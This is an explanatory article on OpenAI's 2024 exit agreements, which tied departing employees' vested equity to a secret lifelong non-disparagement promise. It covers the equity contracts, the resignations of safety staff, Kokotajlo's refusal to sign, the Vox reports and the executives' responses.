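# OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, the threat to vested equity, and the 2024 Right to Warn letter

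## OpenAI's staff equity and the contracts employees sign on leaving

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at the news site Vox, revealed that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told departing employees to promise never to criticise it or lose equity they had already earned. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported that within a week OpenAI had apologised, struck the wording from its standard exit contract and begun releasing most former employees from the promise. On 4 June eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published the Right to Warn letter, an open letter asking AI companies for protected ways to raise concerns about the dangers of the technology.

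### A nonprofit in control of a capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and they wanted a legal structure that would let them raise it without giving up the mission. OpenAI (2019) called the result a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit and the nonprofit would receive anything beyond it. For the first investors the limit was 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million stake could pay out at most $1 billion.

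The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions, including payouts, where the interests of investors and staff might conflict with the mission. Every employee and investor also signed paperwork, headed by a large purple box, accepting that the mission came first even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. Accepting that risk was different from agreeing to forfeit equity for criticizing the company.

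OpenAI later added more layers to the structure. According to Parr's *You Can Separate a For-Profit Company From a Nonprofit*, the nonprofit owned a holding company, which owned most of the for-profit company. The nonprofit controlled the for-profit company through another entity, and Microsoft had a minority stake. Employees held their equity through the holding company, Aestas, which pooled their stakes with those of the nonprofit and other investors, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*.

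That arrangement lasted until 28 October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes its replacement as a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit still controls and in which everyone holds ordinary stock. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that the change also removed the caps on returns.

### Units, vesting and tender offers

In 2019 OpenAI said it wanted to offer "startup-like equity" to attract employees. Piper noted that OpenAI staff, like those at many Silicon Valley startups, often get most of their expected pay as equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, said his equity made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*. The sums have grown since, and stock-based compensation averaged $1.5 million across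 roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Fore (2026), *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*.

Most startups grant employees shares or options to buy shares. In 2024, OpenAI instead granted "profit participation units", as Sherwood News explains. Each unit was a claim on a portion of the company's future profits. Since nobody knew whether or when those profits would come, a unit was in practice worth whatever an investor would pay for it.

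Such a grant vests, meaning that employees come to own it in portions as they stay at the company. Under a common startup schedule, a quarter vests on the first anniversary and nothing vests before then. OpenAI has since dropped this initial wait, called the "cliff" (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*). Under a schedule with a cliff, an engineer with units worth $2 million, vesting over four years, would take nothing if she left after eleven months. If she left after thirty months, and the units had vested monthly since the first anniversary, she would take 30/48 of the grant, or $1.25 million at the original price, and give up the rest.

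Employees expect to lose unvested equity when they leave. But Piper wrote that they tend to assume a company can't take back vested equity (a "clawback"), any more than it can take back salary it has already paid.

Even vested equity may be hard to sell. An employee of a listed company such as Microsoft can generally sell vested shares on a stock exchange at a public price. OpenAI, however, was private. According to *Exit Strategies and Liquidity*, a guide from the SEC, the US securities regulator, holders can resell a private company's securities only if they register the sale or qualify for an exemption. Employees of large private companies therefore often wait for a tender offer, a sale organised or approved by the company in which holders may sell to chosen buyers.

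OpenAI has held several. In one that it wrapped up in 2023, investors bought employees' units at a price implying a valuation of about $27 billion, The Information reported. The next closed in February 2024. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024), it valued the company at $86 billion, more than three times as much. Anyone leaving that spring was therefore deciding about an asset whose price had recently soared, and which might well keep rising. (It did. By August 2025 Fortune (2025) was reporting talks on a staff share sale at $500 billion.)

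Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*, described in detail a later tender offer that shows most clearly how much power such offers leave with the company. In December 2024 the Japanese group SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI equity at $210 a share. About 400 people qualified, all of whom had received their equity more than two years before, and each could sell up to $10 million. But the eligible equity came to $2 billion, so the offer might not cover everything people wanted to sell. In that case current employees would have priority, and former employees could count on selling only $2 million each.

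Earlier offers had stricter rules, Goldman reported, which made it harder for former employees to take part and penalised those who joined competitors. A former employee whom OpenAI shut out of a tender offer would still own the units, but would have little prospect of selling them until the company let them into a later offer or went public.

### What each contract forbids

People leaving an American technology company may be bound by a confidentiality agreement, a non-disparagement clause and a general release. Each forbids different things, though a single document sometimes contains more than one of them.

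A confidentiality agreement, or NDA, is a promise not to reveal non-public information. Employees often sign one when they are hired, and it still binds them after they leave. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit documents, but The Decoder noted that he still could not speak freely because of what he had signed when he joined. A former employee can breach a confidentiality agreement without disparaging anyone, for example by praising the next model and mentioning the secret date when its training will finish.

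A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise. Writing that "OpenAI cares more about product launches than about safety" would breach one, even if the writer relied entirely on newspaper reports and revealed no secrets. These clauses often have no time limit, according to the *nondisparagement clause* entry in IRMI's insurance glossary, and are sometimes mutual, so the employer may not disparage the employee either.

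Someone who signs a general release gives up legal claims against the employer. The release typically covers claims "known or unknown", as in a sample from the legal software company Gavel's clause library, so it can include claims over wrongs the person has not yet discovered. It is meant to prevent a former OpenAI employee from suing over an unpaid bonus, for example, but a release alone does not stop that person from criticising the company in public. A release can also contain other promises. Gavel's sample includes non-disparagement promises, and OpenAI's general release also contained further promises.

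An insider's criticism is valuable because the insider knows things outsiders don't. The confidentiality agreement stops former employees from revealing what they know, and the non-disparagement clause stops them from criticizing the company, so they can say little about it that isn't positive.

A promise not to disparage a company can cover true statements, whereas defamation law generally punishes only false ones. The law firm Jaburg Wilk recounts a 2009 decision in which a defendant argued that a company's non-disparagement clause was too vague to enforce. The court disagreed and used the Oxford English Dictionary's definition of "disparage", which includes "to lower in credit or esteem". An accurate account of a safety failure would disparage almost any company under that definition.

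A non-disparagement clause in a private contract cannot override the duty to testify truthfully and does not apply to government proceedings, as the law firm Mintz (2015) points out. In some settlements that need a court's approval, such as those over unpaid wages, judges typically reject the clause or insist on an exception for truthful statements, according to The National Law Review's *Negotiating and Enforcing Anti-Disparagement Clauses*. Employers also have trouble proving how much a critical remark has cost them. The same article suggests setting a sum for damages in the contract or seeking a court order that the person stop, though a court may refuse to enforce too large a sum as a penalty. An employer that still controls the speaker's equity can use that control as a quicker remedy.

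Under contract law, a promise generally binds only if each side gives the other something, which lawyers call consideration. An employer that wants a departing employee to sign a release and a non-disparagement clause usually offers severance pay, which the employee would not otherwise get. An employee who refuses severance is no worse off than before, but one who refuses when equity is at stake could lose something they have already earned.

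### The November 2023 board crisis and the departures that followed

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship* reported that 738 of 770 employees signed a letter calling for his return. Employees' equity was also at stake. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the company's commercial prospects made their holdings worth millions, and the $86 billion tender offer was then pending. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the offer was back on track once Altman was reinstated. Employees' finances thus depended closely on decisions at the top, though this does not show that they signed for the money, since many also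 feared that the company would collapse.

Altman returned within days. Three of the four directors who had removed him, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, lost their seats. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an inquiry by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety. The board also announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Tech Brew reported in 2026, citing The New Yorker, that the inquiry produced no written report, so outsiders had only the summary.

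Then safety staff began to leave. Several belonged to the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up in July 2023 to work out how people could keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves. The list below combines one from The Decoder with one from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI: Exodus*. The two lists differ slightly on who counted as safety staff.

| Name | Work at OpenAI | Departure | Explanation at the time |
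|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Superalignment | Resigned 15 February 2024 | "No comment" |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment | Dismissed 11 April | Alleged leak |
| Pavel Izmailov | Superalignment | Dismissed 11 April | Alleged leak |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance | Resigned by 18 April | Had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as AGI neared |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Policy and governance | Resigned by mid-May | Took a post at the Institute for Law & AI |
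| Ryan Lowe | Safety research | Left by mid-May | Had other projects under way |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, co-head of Superalignment | Announced 14 May | A "personally meaningful" new project |
| Jan Leike | Co-head of Superalignment | Announced 14 May | "I resigned" |

Some of these departures may have had ordinary causes, and Sutskever said on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI safely. Still, the number of departures was large for a small field. Mowshowitz put the Superalignment team at about 20 people. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's later estimate that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August 2024, though he could not say why each of them had left.

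Most of them said little, which puzzled outsiders. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, recalled that "What did Ilya see?" had been a running joke since the board crisis. People half-seriously imagined a frightening secret project. The forum post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* called the reasons unclear, "as usual when safety people leave OpenAI". Lukas Gloor, a commenter whose reaction Mowshowitz collected, thought the two men had probably signed non-disparagement agreements. Piper wrote that speculation spread because "no one who had once worked at OpenAI was talking". But on 17 May Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Piper's first article on the exit agreements appeared the same day.

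## How OpenAI's exit terms tied vested equity to silence, 2019 to April 2024

The terms that Piper described came from several documents. Employees accepted some terms when they joined OpenAI and received equity, and saw the rest only after they resigned. Two leaked documents show how the terms worked together. One is the agreement that Aestas (2023), the holding company for staff equity, adopted on 10 April 2023. The other is a packet that OpenAI (2024) gave to people who resigned, containing an offboarding letter and a contract headed "General Release".

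OpenAI was asking departing staff not to criticise it before they had equity to lose. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dates the practice to 2017 at the latest. Someone who worked at OpenAI that year, when it was only a nonprofit, commented on the post that the exit agreement didn't threaten equity because staff had none. The threat became possible in 2019, when OpenAI set up the capped-profit company and began granting equity in it. The post suggested that more than 500 people might have signed exit agreements by May 2024, but it based that number on a list of former staff rather than a count of signatures, and several people on the list replied that they had never signed. Piper commented that OpenAI had not offered an agreement to Geoffrey Irving, later research director at the UK AI Safety Institute, so the company may not always have applied the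 policy evenly.

### What the holding company could do to vested units

Employees held their units in Aestas, LLC through a second company, Aestas Management Company. The 2023 agreement applied its rules on leaving separately to each employee's portion of the management company's stake, by "looking through" that company.

Most of those rules were ordinary. Section 7.5(b) followed the common startup vesting schedule of four years with a one-year cliff, unless the company agreed otherwise with someone. Anyone who left lost their unvested equity.

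Section 7.5(c) put vested units at risk too. A departing employee had 60 days to sign and deliver "a general release of claims" against the company and its other members. If she did not, her vested units dropped to zero, effective from the day she left, and she had to return any payouts she had received on them since then. If an employee died, the estate had the same 60 days to sign. Cancellation was the default and required no decision by OpenAI, and only a signed release could prevent it.

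The release also had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". Aestas accepted three limits on what it could demand, none of which mentioned speech. It could not use the release to reduce a leaver's right to have the company cover certain legal costs and losses (indemnification). It also could not take away payouts that it already owed her and had failed to make through gross negligence or wilful misconduct, or her rights over anything that happened after she left.

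A separate power covered people the company removed. Section 7.3(b) lists six grounds on which Aestas could require a member to withdraw, and the first is no longer working at OpenAI. The second, 7.3(b)(2), applied if there was "Cause", or if the company determined in good faith that keeping the person as a full member would be "materially adverse" to its interests. Section 7.5(d) let Aestas cancel all the units of someone removed on the second ground, at its "sole and absolute discretion". It could also demand the return of payouts dating back to the act that prompted the removal. Both powers applied even to people who had signed a release.

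An ordinary resignation did not trigger section 7.5(d) and, oddly, neither did leaking. Misusing confidential information was a separate ground for removal but not one that led to cancellation, though the company could presumably have argued that a serious leak was also materially adverse to its interests. It is less clear whether Aestas could have used the power against someone who had already left, since there was no longer a member to remove. The people most exposed were probably those still at the company.

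A departing employee who signed the release kept her units but went from being a member to what the agreement calls an "assignee". She could receive payouts but could not vote or see the company's books. If she suspected that Aestas had underpaid her, she could hire an accounting firm to inspect the accounts, at her own expense and at most once a year. The firm could tell her only whether she had received everything she was owed.

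Under section 7.8(g), the company could also force an assignee to sell her interest at any time for cash equal to its "Fair Market Value". She had no right to make the company buy. The units had no public market, and so no obvious price, and the company chose when to buy. OpenAI's valuation more than tripled between its 2023 tender offer and the one that closed in February 2024. If unit prices rose in proportion, someone the company had bought out for $2 million at the earlier price would have missed a further gain of about $4.4 million.

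Section 7.9 let the manager of Aestas, an OpenAI company, decide when a tender offer took place, how many units people could sell, at what price, and which holders could take part. Section 7.2 barred members from transferring units in any other way without the company's consent. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who went on to lead research at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that OpenAI would not let her donate her units or give them to another employee. She made a legally binding pledge in 2021 to donate 80 percent of her OpenAI equity, and sold all her equity in 2023.

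### The letter and the General Release

Most of the offboarding letter dealt with final pay, expense reports, key cards and health insurance, and none of it mentioned criticism of OpenAI. In the middle of the letter, OpenAI told the employee that if she had vested units, she was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them, citing section 4 of the agreements under which she had received them. The letter also declared her a "Withdrawn Member" as of her last day, which started the 60-day period in the Aestas agreement.

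The General Release has 25 numbered paragraphs, two of them blank. Under paragraph 1, an employee who signed would "retain all equity Units" that had already vested, and under paragraph 2 she would get nothing else. OpenAI was offering departing employees no severance, only what they thought they already owned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer quoted in Vox and then in Business Insider, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual". OpenAI could answer that the units had come with a condition from the start, since employees had accepted that they would have to sign a release, but that answer covers only the kind of release they had agreed to.

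Much of the document was a release of claims. In paragraph 6 the employee gave up claims over unpaid wages, discrimination, retaliation, whistleblowing and many other matters, including claims she didn't know about. California's civil code normally excludes unknown claims from a general release, so in paragraph 7 she waived that protection. Under paragraph 5 she could still file charges with a government agency, give it information and take part in its investigations. But she gave up her right to any money, such as back pay, from a claim the agency pursued on her behalf. This restriction later became part of a dispute over whether the agreements were lawful.

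Paragraph 10 required the employee to keep the contract's terms confidential "now and forever". She could tell her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant, spouse or partner, parents and children, but she was liable if any of them told someone else. The paragraph made exceptions for disclosures required by law, rights under labour law that nobody can sign away, and information about sexual harassment or abuse.

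Piper wrote in her first article, as excerpted by the programmer Simon Willison, that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. The agreement's wording is slightly narrower, since it covers the "terms" and the settlement amount. A former employee could perhaps have said that she had signed a release, but not that it stopped her from criticising OpenAI, because that restriction was one of its terms.

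Paragraph 12 restated the duty of confidentiality. Its examples of proprietary information included policies, staffing, practices and "philosophies", as well as trade secrets and computer programs. The employee needed written consent from the chief operating officer to disclose any of it. The confidentiality agreement she had signed when she was hired also stayed in force.

Paragraph 14 contained the ban on criticism and the employee's promise not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with its employees, founders, suppliers and investors. The employee agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party. The paragraph had no exception for true statements and no end date. It protected OpenAI and its officers, directors, employees, affiliates and equity holders, so criticizing Altman could have breached it, and perhaps criticizing an investor.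 OpenAI made no similar promise in return.

The ban covered only statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", which might have allowed a complaint to a friend over dinner, but hardly a critical newspaper article. The agreement had no exception for warning the public about a danger. It did exempt rights under the National Labor Relations Act, which protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions. It also let employees comply with the law or a valid order from a court or agency, but only as far as required, and they had to notify OpenAI's HR department promptly of any such order.

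People who had signed disagreed with outsiders about how much paragraph 14 prohibited. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* interpreted the promise not to interfere as covering almost anything that might damage OpenAI's business, including its valuation. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had been bound by one of the agreements, objected that the promise was meant only to stop people from poaching OpenAI's business relationships. The authors added his objection to the post and said they were not confident he was wrong. Barnes recalled assuming that the ban on disparagement could not cover true and reasonable criticism, because that seemed absurd. An arbitrator might have agreed with her, but the paragraph contains no exception for such criticism.

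Under Paragraph 11, an employee who broke her promises was liable without limit for any damages OpenAI might incur. If OpenAI established a breach, it could also recover its legal costs and any "payments" it had made under the agreement, expressly including equity. The paragraph also mentions "non-competition" obligations, though nothing in the release forbids working for a competitor, which suggests that the drafter adapted an older template.

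Several less conspicuous paragraphs strengthened OpenAI's position:

- **Paragraph 9:** the employee declared that she was signing voluntarily and without duress, and that she had used a lawyer or chosen not to.
- **Paragraph 16:** she declared that she had not relied on any statement outside the contract. If someone in HR had told her that OpenAI would never enforce the ban, she could not easily have held the company to it.
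- **Paragraph 19:** only a document signed by both sides could change the agreement.
- **Paragraph 20:** disputes went to private arbitration in San Francisco, with the two sides splitting the cost and the loser generally paying the winner's legal fees. Either side could still ask a court for an injunction.

Under paragraph 24, the release became void if the employee did not sign it within seven days, although the Aestas agreement gave her 60. If she missed the seven-day deadline, she needed OpenAI to send her another release to sign in the time she had left.

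### How a promise to sign a release became a promise not to criticise

Section 7.5(c) required departing employees to sign a general release, but it did not mention that the release would stop them from criticising OpenAI. It described an ordinary release, covering claims about the company up to the day of departure, and the offboarding letter also called the document a "release of claims agreement". An employee who had read the section when she joined would first have seen the ban on criticism in paragraph 14 of the document she received when she resigned, when her vested units already depended on her signing it.

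Piper wrote that no one she had spoken to at OpenAI had given the line about a release much thought. Paragraph 10 forbade former employees to reveal the terms, so each new group of employees accepted the condition without hearing from them what it led to. OpenAI's managing company signed the 2023 version of the Aestas agreement for existing members under a power of attorney.

Whether the Aestas agreement allowed OpenAI to add a ban on criticism depends mostly on the phrase "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". On a broad reading, OpenAI could reject any release that did not contain the ban. It could also have rejected any release that did not contain a promise never to work in AI again, for example, so a departing employee would have owned her vested units only if she accepted whatever OpenAI asked for. On a narrow reading, the phrase let OpenAI settle only the wording of a release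 of claims.

The narrow reading fits the rest of section 7.5(c) better. The three limits on what OpenAI could demand all concern legal and financial rights, as one would expect if the drafters were thinking only about claims. OpenAI could reply that the drafters listed three things the release must not do and so left everything else open. A commenter in *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex employees*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, sided with the departing employees, arguing that contract law does not usually let one side impose new terms on the other without giving something in return. But the commenter had not seen the contracts and warned that California law might differ.

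In another thread on the same forum, *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, a commenter called the arrangement "a trick", saying that OpenAI's document met the requirement for a release but also contained additional terms. The commenter suggested that departing employees have their own lawyers draft a release instead. On the narrow reading, this should have worked, but OpenAI could have rejected it, and the employee would then have had to win a legal dispute to keep her units.

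### What happens to $2 million of units

Suppose an engineer's last day at OpenAI is 1 March 2024 and her vested units are worth $2 million. OpenAI sends her the release that day. She has until 8 March to sign that copy, and until 30 April to meet the deadline in the Aestas agreement.

A departing employee who signs keeps the units she already had. She can't sell them until OpenAI lets her into a tender offer, and the company may buy her out first. In signing, she gives up almost any legal claim she had against OpenAI and agrees not to criticise it for the rest of her life.

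If she refuses, the release becomes void after 8 March. Her units fall to zero as of 1 March unless she delivers a release that the company accepts by 30 April. If Aestas paid her $20,000 on those units during April, she must return that too. Refusing costs her $2 million, but she is free to criticise OpenAI using public information and keeps her right to sue. The confidentiality agreement from her first day at work still binds her.

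Suppose she signs, and a year later publishes an essay, citing only newspaper reports, which argues that OpenAI released a model before testing it properly. OpenAI would have to prove a breach, normally in front of an arbitrator. If it succeeded, it could take back the $2 million of units and also claim damages and legal costs. With damages of $300,000 and costs of $200,000, she would lose $2.5 million. She would have done better to refuse to sign, so anyone who thought they might want to speak later had to decide within a week of receiving the release.

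OpenAI could also leave her out of the next tender offer without going to an arbitrator. She would still own $2 million of units, but she could not sell them.

OpenAI does not seem to have carried out its threat to cancel vested equity. In May 2024 it told former staff that it had "not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Not everyone felt threatened. Barnes was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity or stop her from selling it. She thought the agreement probably had some effect on her, but mainly because she wanted a reputation for honoring what she signed, so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. Hilton thought it possible that some signers had felt quite constrained and that others had never noticed the clause.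 But someone with most of her family's wealth in units would have had to risk that wealth to find out whether OpenAI meant the threat.

### Why secret terms made silence misleading

When hundreds of people leave a company and almost none criticise it, an outsider can reasonably conclude that they had little to complain about only if they were free to speak.

Suppose 1,000 people leave a company, 400 of them with serious concerns about it. If they are free to speak, half of those 400 do so. Of the 800 who stay silent, 200 are concerned. An observer should therefore lower the estimated chance that a silent leaver is concerned from 40 percent to 25 percent, which makes her silence mildly reassuring.

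If all 1,000 have signed a ban on criticism, and only 2 percent of the concerned people speak anyway, 8 people speak. Of the 992 who stay silent, 392 are concerned, or about 40 percent, so an observer learns almost nothing from their silence. But an observer who doesn't know about the ban will still estimate that 25 percent of the silent people are concerned.

The same sum as a formula, where *c* is the share of leavers who are concerned and *s* is the share of those who speak:

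P(concerned, given silence) = *c*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *cs*)

With *c* at 0.4, the result is 0.25 when *s* is 0.5 and about 0.395 when *s* is 0.02.

This observer at least knew that 40 percent of leavers had concerns. Real observers don't have that figure and may try to estimate it from the number of critics. Someone who sees 8 critics and believes that half of all concerned people speak up will conclude that only 16 of the 1,000 leavers were concerned, when the true number is 400, or 25 times as many.

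When everyone knows about a ban on criticism, outsiders lose information, but they can allow for this by treating silence as uninformative. The secrecy clause in paragraph 10 made OpenAI's ban misleading because it hid the ban, so people went on treating silence as good news. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* makes the same point without the arithmetic.

The ban's effect also depends on how many people would have spoken without it, and half may be far too high. Barnes thought that other pressures did more to discourage safety criticism. Confidentiality agreements already covered anything a person had seen inside the company, so the ban on disparagement mattered only for criticism based on public information. AI companies could also retaliate informally, for example by becoming less willing to collaborate or making life harder for a critic's former colleagues. And many researchers preferred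 to be seen as neutral experts. If these pressures meant that only 10 percent of concerned leavers would have spoken even without the ban, then 360 of the 960 silent leavers would have been concerned, or 37.5 percent. The ban would then have changed that share by only about two percentage points.

Even so, the secrecy could matter a lot in individual cases. The post pointed out that some former OpenAI staff had moved into senior jobs at the American and British AI safety institutes and at organisations that evaluate AI models, and questioned how people could judge OpenAI fairly while bound not to criticise it. Hilton replied that people in such jobs already had good reason not to disparage AI companies in public, and that several of the jobs required them to give up their equity anyway. He said he would be surprised if they had felt very constrained in their official work.

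Another commenter answered that outsiders had no way to check. If an evaluator discloses that she owns OpenAI equity, readers can take that into account when she writes about the company. They would also want to know that she had kept the equity by promising not to criticise OpenAI, but she had promised to keep that secret too. Even if the promise never influenced her work, readers would have only her word for it.

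The post proposed that everyone free of such an agreement say so publicly. The idea came from "warrant canaries", statements on some companies' websites that they have never received a secret government demand for customer data. If a company removes its statement, readers can guess why. Similarly, statements from former OpenAI staff who were free to speak would draw attention to those who weren't. In the example above, where half of concerned people speak when free, an observer could apply the 25 percent figure to former employees who said they were free and had no criticism, and a figure closer to 40 percent to those who said nothing.

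## How the terms became public in May 2024, and what executives knew

The secrecy clause in OpenAI's exit contract bound only the people who signed it, so those who read the contract and refused had not promised to keep its terms secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. A few short comments he posted on LessWrong gave outsiders early evidence that OpenAI was making departing employees' equity depend on signing the contract.

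### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo was replying to a forum user, simeon_c, who thought Kokotajlo had probably lost a lot of money by not signing. The user suggested that AI safety funders repay some of it, both to reward him and to encourage others to refuse. Kokotajlo confirmed that he had taken on no new obligations when he left. He wrote that the equity was hard to value but would probably have been at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. Another user asked whether he meant 85 percent of what the family still had or of what it would have had with the equity. He meant the latter, so by his estimate he had given up nearly six times what the family kept.

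He explained that he had given up what he saw as most of his family's wealth because he wanted to be able to criticise the company in the future. He did not yet know what he would want to say, was "a bit scared of media attention", and wasn't sure the sacrifice had been worth it.

Other users argued about whether that was sensible. One wondered if Kokotajlo could have done more good by keeping the money and giving it away. Another answered that anyone who had signed such an agreement with a leading AI company, especially a non-disparagement agreement, should probably not lead work on AI safety or policy, and that Kokotajlo had a decent chance of leading such work. A third, who had signed at least three confidentiality agreements with OpenAI, including one just to visit the office and give a talk, considered them routine and thought this went too far. But this user agreed that secret non-disparagement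 agreements should disqualify people from roles in which others might take their silence as a good sign.

The thread also shows how unusual OpenAI's terms were. Companies normally offer severance pay in return for a signature, so one user assumed that Kokotajlo meant unvested equity, which people lose when they quit. The user later corrected this and called OpenAI's equity terms "unusually brutal".

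Others also resisted. Vox reported that most former employees gave in under pressure but some persisted, and OpenAI's statement of 22 May referred to cases in which "people didn't sign the departure documents". Kokotajlo, however, had spoken publicly about resisting, under his own name.

### The first report and Altman's apology

On Monday 13 May 2024, OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that let ChatGPT hold a spoken conversation. The next day Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the heads of OpenAI's Superalignment team, announced that they were leaving, and attention shifted to why nobody who left would explain themselves. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) offered an answer on Friday 17 May. Piper reported that she had seen the exit agreement, described its lifelong ban on criticism and its threat to vested equity, and wrote that Kokotajlo had publicly confirmed giving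 up a large sum.

OpenAI did not comment in time for publication. Afterwards, a spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources close to OpenAI saw this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was one, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

The spokesperson and the sources could both have been right. A company rarely has to carry out a threat that almost everyone gives in to, so OpenAI could truthfully say it had never cancelled vested equity even if the threat had been very effective. Kokotajlo's case was not yet a counterexample, because the agreement that governed staff equity gave departing employees 60 days to deliver a release. Anyone whose last day fell in April 2024 had until at least 31 May. But the promise about the future was new, and it contradicted the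 letters OpenAI had been sending to people who resigned.

In a post on X on Saturday 18 May, which Vox later reproduced, chief executive Sam Altman repeated that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and would not do so over an unsigned agreement. He also admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", which he said should never have appeared in any document or communication. He called it one of his few real embarrassments as head of the company. He wrote "i did not know this was happening" and said he should have.

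Altman added that his team had been fixing the standard paperwork for about a month, and that any former employee who had signed an old agreement and was worried about it could contact him. A user replying to Kokotajlo in simeon_c's thread noticed that the offer did not mention people who had refused to sign. Those who had signed would have had to tell OpenAI's chief executive that they were worried about the ban before they could be sure they were free to criticise the company.

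### How OpenAI pressed people to sign

Four days later, on 22 May, Vox published a second report and some of the documents behind it. Former employees had supplied material for the report, and any who had signed the release risked losing their units by sharing it, because the release required them to keep its terms secret. The leaked documents totalled hundreds of pages and included emails in which OpenAI's representatives urged people to sign.

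In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review them, a representative answered that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". A representative warned a second employee, who had asked for two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity", adding that this was true for everyone and that the company was "just doing things by the book".

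The equity agreement gave departing employees 60 days to sign the release, but OpenAI held them to a week, even when they asked for time to get legal advice. The release also had them declare that they had either used a lawyer or chosen not to. They had little choice in the matter if they had only a week to find an employment lawyer, explain an unusual equity structure and get an opinion on a long contract.

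One former employee declined to sign the first version and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped telling him that it could cancel his units, and instead warned him in new papers that if he did not sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or any other sale the company arranged. He would have kept his units but had almost no way to sell them. He described the company's methods to Vox as a "legal retaliation toolbox".

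The new threat, to exclude people from tender offers, had clear advantages for OpenAI over cancelling their units. Cancelling someone's units would have invited a lawsuit over whether a requirement to sign a release of claims could include a lifelong ban on criticism, but the equity agreement plainly let the company decide who could sell in a tender offer. Altman's apology dealt only with cancellation, and as Vox pointed out, OpenAI could shut people out of every sale and still truthfully say that it had never clawed anything back.

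Vox asked OpenAI whether it had used this tactic or planned to. A spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect that to change. The question was about people who hadn't signed, and the reply did not address them. The reply is also hard to reconcile with Goldman's later report on the SoftBank tender offer, which said that earlier offers had penalised people who joined competitors.

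When a former employee questioned the legality of the arrangement, someone at OpenAI dropped one threat, wrote another and cited the equity agreement as the authority for it. OpenAI's leaders described the clause roughly as one that had sat in a template without anyone thinking about it, but whoever wrote the new threat had thought about how the company could use his equity to make him sign. Vox could not establish who had authorised this response, so the episode shows that somebody acting for the company understood the arrangement, but not that Altman or any other senior executive did.

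### What the signatures prove

In an internal message leaked to Vox, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, acknowledged that the provision had existed since 2019. "The team did catch this ~month ago", he wrote, and he took the blame for how long it had lasted. Altman and Kwon both presented the provision as an oversight, but executives, including the two of them, had signed the leaked documents.

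| Signatory | Position | Document | Relevant terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Agreement of the holding company Aestas, 10 April 2023 | Vested units fall to zero unless the leaver delivers an acceptable release; the company decides who may sell in tender offers |
| Jason Kwon | Chief strategy officer | Offboarding letter | The leaver must sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units |
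| Diane Yoon | Vice president of people (had left by 22 May 2024) | Offboarding letter | As above |
| Brad Lightcap | Chief operating officer | General Release | The leaver keeps vested units and promises never to disparage OpenAI |

Some outlets drew stronger conclusions from this than others. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that the documents suggested Altman did know. Business Insider wrote only that the new report questioned his claim. Vox itself said the signatures complicated the executives' account and that it was hard to understand how they could have signed such papers without realising what was going on.

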